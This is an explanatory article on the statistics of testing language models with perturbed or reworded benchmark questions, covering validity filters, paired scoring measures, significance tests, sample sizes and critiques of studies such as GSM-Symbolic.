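They accept the pair if its score is above a threshold. Questions are neither true nor false, so a tester using this method on a benchmark should first turn each one into a statement, such as "The capital of Chile is Santiago". The version that replaces Chile with China, "The capital of China is Santiago", would then fail.

Inference models can give high scores to ungrammatical text, so Chen and Besenk also check fluency. They use the language model GPT-2 to compute each text's perplexity, a measure of how unexpected its words are. They reject a perturbed item if its perplexity exceeds the original's by more than about 35%. This check suits paraphrases but not typos, which are supposed to look wrong.

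Hyun and colleagues keep every item and instead multiply the rate at which a perturbation changes the model's answers by a similarity score for the original and perturbed texts. In their illustration, a mild perturbation has a rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87, which gives 0.29. A heavy one, which turns "All good for purpose" into "All od fr purpe", has a rate of 0.68 but a similarity of 0.11, which gives 0.07. The product can be used to rank perturbations, but it can't be compared with an accuracy figure because it is no longer the share of items on which the model failed.

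In the last step, people review a sample. They should see the source and perturbed items but not the model's answers, because knowing that the model failed may affect whether they consider the change fair. The sample should include both accepted and rejected items so that the tester can tell how many valid items the filters have removed.

Filtering can also change the mix of perturbations. *Break, Perturb, Build* (2021), a paper on generating contrast sets automatically, compared results on all the generated items with results on those that paid online workers had marked as valid. The valid items had a different mix of perturbation types from the full set, so the authors also tested the models on a sample of unfiltered items that matched the valid items' mix. Otherwise, a higher score on the valid items might only mean that the harder types had been filtered out more often.

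### Raw and verified prediction changes

Chen and Besenk measured how much such checks affect the results. They tested four versions of small language models, trained to classify film reviews (the SST-2 dataset), news articles (AG News) or software issue reports from GitHub. They started with items that each model had classified correctly, so if a change preserved the correct label, any different prediction was wrong.

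In one set of tests, the researchers masked each word in turn to find the one that most affected the model's prediction. They then either deleted that word or used a separate language model to remove it or replace it with a weaker word. In another set, they inserted misleading words. The table shows the percentage of perturbed items in the first set that changed the prediction of DistilBERT, the smallest of the models. "Verified" means that the item also passed the entailment and fluency checks.

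| Dataset | Deletion, raw | Deletion, verified | Rewriting, raw | Rewriting, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17.57% | 1.71% | 7.10% | 2.54% |
| AG News | 2.37% | 0.84% | 1.56% | 0.86% |
| GitHub issues | 4.03% | 2.42% | 11.08% | 8.48% |

On film reviews, the checks removed about nine-tenths of the failures caused by deletion. Before the checks, deletion seemed more than twice as effective as rewriting, but it produced fewer verified failures. On GitHub issues, over three-quarters of the failures from rewriting passed the checks. Because the share that passes varies so much, a tester can't correct a raw figure by reducing it by a fixed percentage.

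Chen and Besenk conclude that unchecked perturbations greatly overstate how brittle models are. The direction of that conclusion is convincing, but their human review suggests that the size of the correction is uncertain. They had online workers judge a set of 383 pairs. Of 189 pairs that passed the entailment check, the workers judged that 179 kept the correct label, or 94.7%. Of 108 pairs that failed it, they judged that 66 kept the label. (Two column headings in the published table appear to be swapped, and these are the counts that match the reported 94.7%.)

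The checks therefore rejected many perturbed items whose label hadn't changed. The workers thought that 74% of the deletions preserved the label but only 44% read fluently, so many of the rejected deletions may have been clumsy without changing the answer. Users also write clumsily, so whether a failure on clumsy text should count depends on what the tester wants to know.

The checks also let some bad items through: workers judged that the label had changed in about 5% of the pairs that passed the entailment check. The best method, rewriting the most influential word, produced verified failures on an average of 4.63% of its items. If the models correctly changed their predictions on faulty items like those the workers found, such items could account for a large part of the verified failures. The comparison is rough because the workers' sample mixed items from all the methods. Chen and Besenk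 describe the remaining failures as possible errors, not confirmed ones.

One reason may be their low entailment threshold of 0.08, which they chose after examining how many failures each possible threshold would keep. One of their examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". This change has an entailment score of 0.65 and would pass both checks, although few readers would say that the two sentences mean the same thing.

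The percentages come from classifiers with at most about 500 million parameters, so they don't show how often a large general-purpose model would fail. The changes also targeted the words that mattered most to each model. With rewriting, this raised the verified failure rate to 4.63%, from 3.91% for randomly chosen words.

### One question changed in five ways

*Test It Before You Trust It* uses the question "Would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?", whose correct answer is no. The table shows five perturbed versions of this question. The paraphrase and the double negation come from the paper.

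| Change | Perturbed item | Required answer | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Would it be common to find a pengiun in Miami? | Same | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Is a penguin in Miami commonly found? | Same | Yes |
| Opposite word | Would it be uncommon to find a penguin in Miami? | Different | Yes |
| Double negation | Would it be not uncommon to find a penguin in Miami? | Different | No |
| Added word | Would it be common to find a penguin in a Miami zoo? | Same | No |

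The double negation is invalid because "not uncommon" means roughly the same as "common", so the correct answer is still no. A model that answers both versions correctly will give the same answer twice, and the test will count this as a violation.

Inserting the word is invalid because it changes the question. Zoos often keep penguins, so a model can reasonably answer no to the original and yes to the new version. The catalogue includes word insertion as an equivalence relation, but the relation holds only if the inserted word doesn't change the answer.

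Word overlap would catch neither mistake. The zoo question has an overlap of 0.91 with the original and the double negation has 0.75, while the valid paraphrase has only 0.31. Testing entailment in both directions should catch the zoo question, because finding penguins in a Miami zoo doesn't make them common in the city.

The double negation should pass the entailment test, since each version more or less entails the other. Passing is a bad sign for a difference relation, so the tester should instead require the two statements to contradict each other, as they do for "common" and "uncommon". The tester can still use the double-negated question by changing the relation to require the same answer.

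## Scoring original and perturbed answers as pairs

Suppose a tester paraphrases 100 labelled questions under an equivalence relation, marks both answers in each pair as right or wrong, and gets these results:

| | Perturbed item right | Perturbed item wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source item right | 76 | 9 | 85 |
| Source item wrong | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Total | 79 | 21 | 100 |

The totals give ordinary accuracy, which is 85% on the original items and 79% on the perturbed items. With only 100 pairs, this net drop of 6 percentage points could be due to chance.

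The other measures come from the four inner cells. When the wording changed, the model lost 9 questions it had answered correctly and gained 3 it had missed. Together these are the correctness flips, which make up 12% of the pairs, whereas the net drop subtracts the gains from the losses. The model answered both items correctly in 76 pairs, so its strict accuracy is 76%. Of the 85 questions it got right in the original wording, it lost 9, or 10.6%.

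Two accuracy figures don't determine how many answers changed between right and wrong. If a paper reports only 85% on 100 original questions and 79% on their perturbed versions, the model could have got both versions right in anywhere from 64 to 79 pairs. At 79, it lost six correct answers and gained none, so 6% of the pairs flipped. At 64, it lost 21 and gained 15, so 36% flipped. A tester should therefore keep the two answers to each question together and publish all four counts: both right, only the original right, only the perturbed version right, and both wrong.

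### Losses and gains that cancel

Suppose another model takes the same test. It gets both items right in 75 pairs, both wrong in 5, only the original right in 10, and only the perturbed version right in 10. Its accuracy is 85% on both wordings, so the net drop is zero, even though its correctness changed in 20% of the pairs.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several paraphrases of each question from two tests of factual knowledge and two of mathematics. They turned off random sampling so that it couldn't change the answers. They then compared each model's result on the original wording with its most common result across the wordings, which they call the majority vote.

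On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote. The published rates imply that it answered 65 of 385 questions correctly in the original wording. Under the majority vote, 22 of those answers became incorrect and 22 others became correct, so about 11% of the questions flipped while accuracy stayed the same.

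The paper gives a higher figure for this model, a "mismatch rate" of 23.1%, or 89 questions, because it counts any change among three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. The 89 include the 44 flips and another 45 questions that moved between "incorrect" and "not attempted". Those 45 changes don't affect accuracy, but a user might care a great deal whether a model gives a false answer or declines to give one.

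### Violations and agreement

A model can also give different wrong answers to the original and reworded versions of a question. If it answers "Lima" when asked for the capital of Chile and "Bogotá" when the question is reworded, it has answered equivalent questions inconsistently, but its correctness hasn't changed because both answers are wrong.

Suppose the two answers differ in 4 of the 12 pairs in the first table where both are wrong. The violations are then the 9 losses, the 3 gains and these 4 pairs, so the violation rate is 16%, while the flip rate is 12%. The violation rate can be higher when questions have more than two options or free-text answers, but the two rates are equal for yes-or-no questions because each has only one wrong answer.

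In the remaining 8 pairs, the model gives the same wrong answer twice. Without labels, a tester would see 84 pairs that agree and couldn't tell the 76 correct ones from these 8. Even perfect agreement doesn't limit the number of errors, since a model that answers "neutral" to every inference question gives matching answers whether or not they are correct.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Six of the models had almost identical accuracies, including 25% on one benchmark and 27% on another. Each question had four options in a fixed order, so these six models probably all chose the same option number nearly every time. A model that always does this is perfectly consistent, because rewording a question never changes its answer. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones tended to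 be less consistent (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models they tended to be more consistent (0.79).

The violation rate can rise even when a model improves. *LGMT* tested DeepSeek Reasoner on pairs of logically equivalent problems, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

| Result for each pair | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 49.89% | 56.71% |
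| Answers differ (violation) | 20.67% | 29.44% |
| Same wrong answer twice | 29.44% | 13.85% |

With the step-by-step prompt, the model solved more problems in both versions, but it also violated more relations. It gave the same wrong answer to both versions less than half as often, and many of the pairs it had previously answered that way evidently became violations. Anyone who looked only at the violation rate would conclude that the prompt had made the model worse.

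### A bound that needs no labels

Although agreement says nothing about correctness, disagreement does. Suppose each question has a single right answer and the rewording hasn't changed it. Two different answers can't both be right, so every violation contains at least one error. If V of N pairs are violations, at least V of the 2N answers are wrong:

mean error rate = wrong answers / 2N ≥ V / 2N = violation rate / 2

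The mean error rate over both wordings is therefore at least half the violation rate. In the example, a violation rate of 16% means that at least 8% of the answers are wrong. Judged against the labels, the model made 15 errors on the source items and 21 on the perturbed items, so the true rate is 36 in 200 answers, or 18%. The bound excludes 20 of these errors. Sixteen are in the 8 pairs with the same wrong answer twice, and the other 4 are in the pairs with two different wrong answers, where the bound includes only one error per pair.

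The bound can be just as loose with real models. GPT-5.2 violated 26.76% of the relations in *LGMT*, so at least 13.4% of its answers must have been wrong. The published figures, which use the benchmarks' labels, imply an actual error rate of at least 29.8%.

A tester can't use the bound to show that an original benchmark score is too high, because the bound applies only to the average over both wordings. In the example, all 16 guaranteed errors could be on the perturbed items, so the original accuracy could be 100%.

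False alarms also weaken the bound. If 4 of the 16 violations came from faulty paraphrases, only 12 would be certain to contain an error, and the bound would fall to 6%. The bound does not hold at all for questions with many right answers, such as "Name a city in Chile".

The violation rate also limits the net drop. *Disagreement-based Active Learning in Online Settings* (2019), a machine learning theory paper, compares two classifiers by how often their outputs differ and by how far apart their error rates are. If one treats the model as one classifier on the source items and another on the perturbed items, these measures are the violation rate and the size of the net drop. Accuracy can change only through correctness flips, and every flip is a violation if each pair has a single right answer. A tester who finds a violation rate of 16% therefore knows, without any labels, that the two accuracies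 differ by at most 16 points.

### Strict accuracy and the number of wordings

Adding wordings can lower strict accuracy but never raise it. How fast it falls depends on whether the failures are spread over all the questions or concentrated on a few. The table compares three hypothetical models that each average 95% accuracy.

| Model | 1 wording | 2 wordings | 6 wordings | 10 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
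| 95% chance of success on every wording of every question, independently | 95% | 90.3% | 73.5% | 59.9% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, right half the time on the rest | 95% | 92.5% | 90.2% | 90.0% |
| Always right on 95% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

For the first model, the six-wording figure is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. This is the lowest strict accuracy one would expect if failures were independent across wordings and accuracy averaged 95%, and real models may do much better. When Faghih and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on the GSM8K word problems, it answered an average of 89.7% of wordings correctly. With about 8.4 paraphrases per question, independent failures at that rate would have given a strict accuracy below 40%. The actual strict accuracy was 70.0%, so the failures must have been concentrated on certain questions.

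A strict accuracy of 70% from nine wordings can't be compared directly with 80% from three wordings. Faghih and colleagues faced this problem when they repeated their analysis with stricter checks on the paraphrases. The average number of paraphrases per question was 8.44, 7.30 or 4.37, depending on the checks. If strict accuracy rises as the number of paraphrases falls, the cause could be better paraphrases or fewer of them.

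Researchers who test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, have a measure that helps with this. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of agents that deal with simulated customers, introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k trials of the same task. If the agent succeeds in c of n trials, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A tester can apply the same formula to wordings. Suppose a model answers 7 of 9 wordings of a question correctly. There are 36 ways to choose two of the nine wordings, and in 21 of them both answers are right, so the estimate for k = 2 is 21/36, or 58%. The tester can then compare this test with one that has five wordings per question by using k = 2 for both.

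*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) specifies computing the estimate for each task and then averaging the results. Raising the overall accuracy to the power k generally gives a different number. For the second model in the table, 0.95⁶ is 73.5%, but strict accuracy on six wordings is 90.2%.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on agents, assumes that trials are independent when it interprets pass^k. Paraphrases that one language model writes for the same question tend to resemble each other, so strict accuracy on them may not predict how well the tested model would handle wordings from many users.

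Adding wordings can also lower the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer every time, but can't raise it, because a new wording can't reduce the number of different answers the model has already given. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* reports a steady fall in that share as the number of paraphrases grew from one to five, and takes the fall as a sign that the paraphrases were varied but faithful to the original meaning. It suggests that a rise might have pointed to faulty paraphrases, but a rise was impossible, and faulty paraphrases would have produced a fall too. The results were nearly the same when the researchers added the paraphrases in reverse order, which is better evidence because it suggests that no single paraphrase was responsible for most of the changes.

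Srikanth and colleagues' measure P_C avoids the problem because it compares only two wordings at a time. Faghih and colleagues report its opposite, the chance that two randomly chosen wordings get different results, which was about 8% for GPT-4.1 on GSM8K. The share of questions with any disagreement was higher, around 26%, because each question had many wordings and one different result was enough for it to count.

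### Names and denominators in recent papers

Papers on reworded questions use many names for these measures, and rates with similar names may have different denominators. The next table applies the terms from two recent papers to the 100 pairs, treating the perturbed item in each pair as the only paraphrase.

| Name | Used by | What it counts | Value for the 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original or static accuracy | Both papers | Source item right | 85 of 100 |
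| Average accuracy | Faghih and colleagues | Right answers in all wordings | 164 of 200 (82%) |
| Best-case accuracy | Faghih and colleagues | At least one wording right | 88 of 100 |
| Strict or consistent accuracy | Both papers | Every wording right | 76 of 100 |
| Mismatch rate | Faghih and colleagues | Original result differs from the majority vote | 12 of 100 |
| Flip rate, correct originals | Faghih and colleagues | Right originals lost | 9 of 85 (10.6%) |
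| Flip rate, incorrect originals | Faghih and colleagues | Wrong originals gained | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Metamorphic oracle violation rate | *LGMT* | Answers differ | 16 of 100 |
| Hidden defect rate | *LGMT* | Source right, perturbed wrong | 9 of 100 |
| False unreported rate | *LGMT* | Same wrong answer twice | 8 of 100 |

Faghih and colleagues' formula for average accuracy includes the original wording as well as the paraphrases. With one paraphrase per question, this halves the apparent effect of rewording. In the example, the net drop is 6 points, but the average is only 3 points below the original accuracy. With eight or nine paraphrases, including the original wording makes little difference.

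Majority-vote accuracy is missing from the table because two wordings that disagree produce a tie. With more wordings, the vote can hide a lot of instability. A model that correctly answers six out of ten wordings of every question has an average accuracy of 60% and a strict accuracy of zero, but a majority-vote accuracy of 100%. GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 94.0% on GSM8K before rewording. After rewording, its average accuracy was 89.7%, a loss of 4.3 points, while its majority-vote accuracy was 93.6%, a loss of 0.4 points.

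The mismatch rate for the 100 pairs is 12% if the tester marks answers only as right or wrong, as the paper does for its main mathematics results. If the tester compares the answers themselves, the 4 pairs with two different wrong answers also count as mismatches, and the rate is 16%.

Best-case accuracy counts a question as correct if the model answers at least one wording correctly, whereas strict accuracy requires every wording, so adding wordings can't lower it. Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as knowledge that the model has but doesn't always use, since a model is very unlikely to guess a free-text answer correctly. That reasoning doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, where someone who guesses at random among four options in each of six wordings has an 82% chance of being right at least once. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) uses the same two measures for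 repeated runs of an agent and describes the share of tasks on which every run succeeds as a pessimistic bound on what the agent can do.

The two flip rates can't be compared directly because they have different denominators. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, the majority vote lost 1.9% of the correct originals and gained 22.4% of the incorrect ones. The model had originally answered about 912 questions correctly and 58 incorrectly, so these rates correspond to 17 losses and 13 gains, which means rewording hurt slightly more often than it helped. These 30 changes are 3.1% of the 970 questions, which matches the published mismatch rate and confirms that its denominator is all the questions.

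The hidden defect rate in *LGMT* is a share of all pairs, although the definition could also be read as a share of only those with a correct source answer. The results show which reading is right, because GPT-5.2's hidden defect rate of 16.50% equals its static accuracy of 73.34% minus its consistent accuracy of 56.84%. As a share of the pairs with a correct source answer, the rate would be 22.5%.

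*LGMT* presents this difference as a measure of how far static benchmarks overestimate ability. But consistent accuracy cannot exceed static accuracy, so a model that loses even one question will show a gap, even if it gains as many as it loses. The published figures put GPT-5.2's net drop between 6.2 and 16.5 points, and the drop is smaller the more problems it got right only in the rewritten version.

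Checks like these can also expose mistakes. Faghih and colleagues report in their main results table that GPT-4.1 gave both right and wrong answers to 15.05% of the GSM8K questions, depending on the wording. But its majority answer was right on 93.6% of the questions, and its answers to all the wordings were right on only 70.0%, so the correct figure must be at least 23.6%. The more detailed figures in the paper's appendix give about 26.5%, which is consistent with that minimum.

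## What small test sets can and cannot show

In the table of 100 paraphrased questions, the model lost 9 correct answers and gained 3, so its accuracy fell by 6 points. Another 100 questions from the same benchmark would give a somewhat different figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows how to quantify this uncertainty when comparing two models on the same benchmarks, and a tester comparing one model's accuracy on two wordings needs to do the same.

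### Testing a drop against chance

McNemar's test, which takes its name from the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses only the pairs that flip. The 76 pairs that the model got right twice and the 12 it got wrong twice are no help in deciding which wording is easier. If rewording is as likely to help as to hurt, each of the 12 flips is like the toss of a fair coin. There are 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely sequences of 12 tosses, and the number with 9, 10, 11 or 12 heads is 220 + 66 + 12 + 1:

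P(9 or more losses) = 299 / 4,096 = 0.073

A split of 9 gains to 3 losses would be just as uneven, so the two-sided p-value is twice this, or about 0.15. If rewording had no overall effect, splits at least this uneven would turn up about 15% of the time. This is not the probability that rewording has no effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so this one isn't significant.

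A confidence interval is more useful because it gives a range of drops that are compatible with the results:

drop = (losses − gains) / N = 6 / 100 = 0.06

standard error = √[losses + gains − (losses − gains)² / N] / N = √11.64 / 100 = 0.034

95% interval = 0.06 ± 1.96 × 0.034

The interval for the 6-point drop runs from about −1 to 13 points, so the true drop could be twice as large, or accuracy could even have risen slightly. With four times as many pairs in the same proportions (36 losses and 12 gains in 400 pairs), the interval is half as wide, about 3 to 9 points, and the p-value is below 0.001.

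A reader who knows only the two accuracies, 85% and 79%, has to treat them as coming from two unrelated sets of questions. The interval for the difference is then about −5 to 17 points. It is wider because one set might happen to contain harder questions, which can't happen when both sets contain the same questions. To get the paired test's precision without pairing, a tester would need about two and a half times as many questions.

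McNemar's test detects bias but not instability. The model described earlier that lost 10 answers and gained 10 gets a p-value of 1.

### How many pairs to test

Testers can estimate the number of pairs they need before they start. Let f be the share of pairs that flip and d the true net drop. When d is small, the standard error of the observed drop is about √(f/N). To be significant, the observed drop must be at least 1.96 standard errors. Observed drops vary around the true one, and 80% of them are higher than the true drop minus 0.84 standard errors. For a test to reach significance 80% of the time, which statisticians call 80% power, the true drop must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

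d = 2.80 × √(f/N), so N = 7.85 × f / d²

The table gives the approximate number of pairs for several cases.

| Share of pairs that flip | 6-point drop | 4-point drop | 2-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 130 | 290 | 1,180 |
| 12% | 260 | 590 | 2,350 |
| 20% | 440 | 980 | 3,920 |

Detecting a drop in accuracy half as large takes four times as many pairs of original and reworded questions. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions. If rewording changes whether the answer is correct in 12% of pairs, even a test using all of the questions would detect a 2-point drop only a little more than half the time.

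With 100 pairs and a 12% flip rate, a tester would detect a true 6-point drop only about four times in ten. Drops that reach significance are also likely to overstate the true drop. If there are 12 flips, a split of 9 to 3 isn't significant but 10 to 2 is (p = 0.04), so every significant drop is at least 8 points. If researchers publish only significant results, readers will see drops of 8 points or more from a model whose true drop is 6.

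The exact test also needs a minimum number of flips to give a significant result. Five flips in the same direction give a p-value of 0.06, and six give 0.03. A set of 50 handwritten pairs with a 12% flip rate has about six flips, so the result can be significant only if all of them are losses or all are gains.

### Finding no violations

Suppose a tester runs 30 pairs and finds no violations. If the true violation rate were 10%, the chance of this would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the rate were 5%, it would be 0.95³⁰, or 21%, which is not unusual at all. The highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible is the one at which the chance of no violations falls to 5%:

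(1 − rate)³⁰ = 0.05, so rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

When a test finds no violations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of pairs. A tester who wants to show that the rate is below 1% therefore needs about 300 pairs without a violation.

A model that passed 30 paraphrases could still fail on nearly one question in ten. On a benchmark where the leading models are a point or two apart, a failure rate that high would be enough to change their order.

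### Several perturbations of the same question

Good source items take effort to find, so testers often write several perturbations of each. Twenty source items with five perturbations each make 100 pairs, but these pairs aren't independent. A model may fail all five perturbed versions of an item for the same reason if it barely solved the original, or pass all five if it knows the topic well.

The amount of information depends on how strongly the results for one source item are correlated. With m perturbations per item and a correlation of r, the number of independent pairs that would be equally informative is

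effective number = N / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 pairs give as much information as 100 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 33, independent pairs. The standard error rises by a factor of √3, so the interval in the running example, which was about −1 to 13 points, widens to about −6 to 18. With a correlation of 1, the 100 pairs give as much information as 20 independent pairs.

Adding more perturbations per item soon stops helping. Fifty for each of the 20 items would make 1,000 pairs, but at the same correlation they would provide only about as much information as 39 independent pairs, and no number of perturbations could raise this above 40. Forty source items with five perturbations each would make 200 pairs, equivalent to about 67 independent pairs.

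The simplest remedy is to calculate the average drop for each source item and treat these 20 averages as the data. Another is the bootstrap, in which a program repeatedly samples the source items with replacement and recalculates the drop each time. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the drop is. The program must draw each source item together with all its perturbations, because drawing individual pairs would treat them as independent and make the confidence interval too narrow.

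### Many relations and many models

A tester who runs 20 comparisons at the 0.05 level should expect one significant result even if rewording never matters. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing each relation on each model quickly increases the number of comparisons. Cho and colleagues ran 36 relations on three models, or 108 combinations. If rewording had no effect, a significance test on each combination would produce about five false positives.

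The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, k. Holm's version is less strict. The tester sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

The effect can be large even with few comparisons. *GSM-SEM* (2026), which tests models on rewritten versions of GSM8K, reports these results for five models when it applies no filter to the rewrites:

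| Model | Change in accuracy | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | −4.75% | below 0.0001 | 0.0100 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −1.35% | 0.0139 | 0.0125 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −1.40% | 0.0346 | 0.0167 |
| GPT-4.1 | −2.81% | 0.0353 | 0.0250 |
| Grok 3 | −1.09% | 0.1652 | 0.0500 |

Four of the five drops are significant on their own, but only the one for Llama 3.1 405B remains significant after the correction. This doesn't show that the other four models were unaffected, which would be an odd conclusion when all five scores fell. The correction guards against making a claim about one particular model picked out from many.

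A tester who wants to know whether rewording hurts models in general can avoid most of the multiple-comparisons problem by choosing one main comparison in advance, such as the average drop in accuracy over all models and relations. Results for individual models and relations can then suggest what to test next. If the tester tries 20 relations but reports only the three that produced violations, readers can't correct for the number of comparisons because they don't know it.

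### Starting from questions the model got right

In *Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?*, Ul Haq and Cabot (2026) gave 60 models the 1,171 questions from 30 sample exams of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board. Only Gemini 3 Flash Preview and a version of GPT-5 reached the 65% pass mark in every exam. Ul Haq and Cabot then gave these two models altered versions of the questions to find out whether they understood the material or had memorised published questions.

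For each model, they selected 87 questions that it had already answered correctly, taking at most one per difficulty level from each exam. They altered the questions in six ways: substituting synonyms, adding one neutral sentence, adding several, reordering the options, adding irrelevant options, and replacing all the options with irrelevant ones plus "none of the above". A professional with an advanced certification from the same board checked that the altered questions kept their meaning. This is a stronger check than most such studies have, and it makes it less likely that faulty alterations caused the models' wrong answers.

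Ul Haq and Cabot kept only questions that each model had originally answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. GPT-5 answered 482 of its 515 altered questions correctly (93.6%) and Gemini answered 471 of 515 (91.5%). Ul Haq and Cabot describe this as a drop in performance, but accuracy could only have stayed the same or fallen.

In the table of 100 pairs, this selection deletes the bottom row. The 9 losses remain and the 3 gains disappear, so a net drop of 6 points becomes an apparent drop of 10.6 points. The model with 10 losses and 10 gains would appear to drop by 11.8 points, although its accuracy on the full set didn't change. McNemar's test is useless after such a selection because the selection rules out gains in advance. GPT-5's 33 losses and no gains, for example, would give a p-value of less than one in four billion.

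If a tester keeps only the questions a model got right and asks them again, its accuracy can drop even if the wording stays the same. A model with a 90% chance of answering any question correctly each time, whatever the wording, would get about 90% of them right the second time, an apparent drop of 10 points. GPT-5 doesn't let users turn off random sampling, so Ul Haq and Cabot ran it three times on the exams and averaged the results. On the 114 easiest questions, it averaged 110.3 correct answers. Since that isn't a whole number, its score must have changed between runs. The researchers don't report rerunning the 87 selected questions in the original wording, which would have shown how many of the 33 errors were due to this variation.

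A fair comparison needs questions chosen without regard to whether the model got them right. Comparing accuracy on the altered questions with accuracy on the whole exam doesn't correct for biased selection. GPT-5 answered about 84% of all 1,171 questions correctly, so that comparison could just as well support the claim that the alterations raised its accuracy by almost 10 points.

The study's 515 altered questions are clustered because they come from 87 originals. If results on questions from the same original have a correlation of 0.5, the 515 questions give about as much information as 150 independent ones. The 95% interval for GPT-5's error rate of 6.4% would then be about 2.5% to 10.3%, compared with about 4.3% to 8.5% if all the questions were independent.

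Ul Haq and Cabot conclude that GPT-5 is more robust to minor changes than Gemini, partly because it made 3 errors after synonym substitution while Gemini made 8. If the two models were equally likely to make each of these 11 errors, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The totals of 33 and 44 errors are also inconclusive, since chance would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time, and more often if errors on the same question tend to occur together.

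Twelve of GPT-5's 33 errors came from replacing all the options. This changes more than the wording, because the model can no longer choose the same option as before and must identify that none of the new ones is right. Without this transformation, GPT-5's error rate is about 5%.

### The dispute over GSM-Symbolic

The best-known argument over the statistics of perturbed benchmarks concerns *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study by Apple researchers. They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which a program could change the names and numbers. Changing the numbers changes the correct answer, so each template also calculates the new answer. The researchers generated 50 variants of each question, 5,000 in all, and compared the accuracy of 25 models on the variants and on the 100 originals.

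Of the 25 models, 22 were less accurate on the variants. Mathstral 7B's accuracy, for example, fell from 80% to 74%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some models had seen GSM8K questions in training. They also hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and most have 27 billion parameters or fewer, so the study is now useful mainly for its method.

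To test for significance, Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the variants into 50 sets of 100, each with one variant of every question. They compared the 50 accuracies with the original accuracy using a one-sample t-test. For Mathstral, the 50 accuracies have a standard deviation of 3.49 points, so their average has a standard error of 0.49. The 6-point drop is about 12 standard errors, so it appears highly significant by this test.

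This test treats the original 80% as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions and has a standard error of 4 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, objected that the comparison involves two datasets and called for a two-sample test, which includes the uncertainty in both. Under that test, Mathstral's 6-point drop is only 1.5 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.14.

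Mirzadeh and colleagues replied in an appendix. They accepted that their results would not be significant under their critics' assumptions, but didn't think extensive statistical testing would add much to the paper's main focus. That view is hard to reconcile with a paper that questions whether reported GSM8K scores are reliable.

The two-sample test isn't ideal either, because it ignores the fact that each variant comes from one of the original questions. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used a method that takes this into account. They reran the benchmark on 20 of the models, leaving out OpenAI's four and one that they couldn't get to work, and fitted this equation to each model's answers:

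log-odds of a correct answer = baseline for the question + β × variant

The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. "Variant" is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so β measures the effect of changing the names and numbers. Each question and its 50 variants share a baseline, which allows some questions to be harder than others. These differences were large. For the model phi-2, a question one standard deviation easier than average had about 12 times the average question's odds of a correct answer. The researchers estimated the uncertainty in β by bootstrapping, with 2,000 resamples of whole questions.

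In this rerun, Mathstral's accuracy fell from 82% to 75.1%. A two-sample test on those figures gives a p-value of about 0.08, whereas the method with baselines gives 0.042. The second method is more sensitive because it uses the link between the originals and their variants, as McNemar's test does.

Eight of the 20 models had significant drops in accuracy before correction for multiple comparisons. After Holm's correction, only phi-2's drop, from 60% to 39.7%, remained significant. Phi-3.5-mini had the next smallest p-value, 0.013, but the correction raised it to 0.25.

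Długosz and colleagues conclude that the effect is far less common than the original paper implied. Their results undermine claims about most individual models, but they are weaker evidence that the effect is rare, because 100 original questions are too few to detect moderate drops reliably. Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 7.1 points, more than Mathstral, but its p-value was 0.078. For Gemma 2 27B, which lost 2.4 points, the interval runs from an 86% reduction in the odds of a correct answer to an 81% increase, so the data barely constrain the effect.

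The results as a whole also look unlikely to be due to chance. If changing names and numbers had no effect, about one of the 20 models would show a significant change, and about half would score lower on the variants. Instead, eight changed significantly and 19 scored lower, with an average drop of 5.3 points across all 20. But the models' results aren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to have unusually easy numbers, most of the models would have scored lower on the variants. A single test of the average drop, bootstrapping over questions, would address this, but Długosz and colleagues analysed each model separately.

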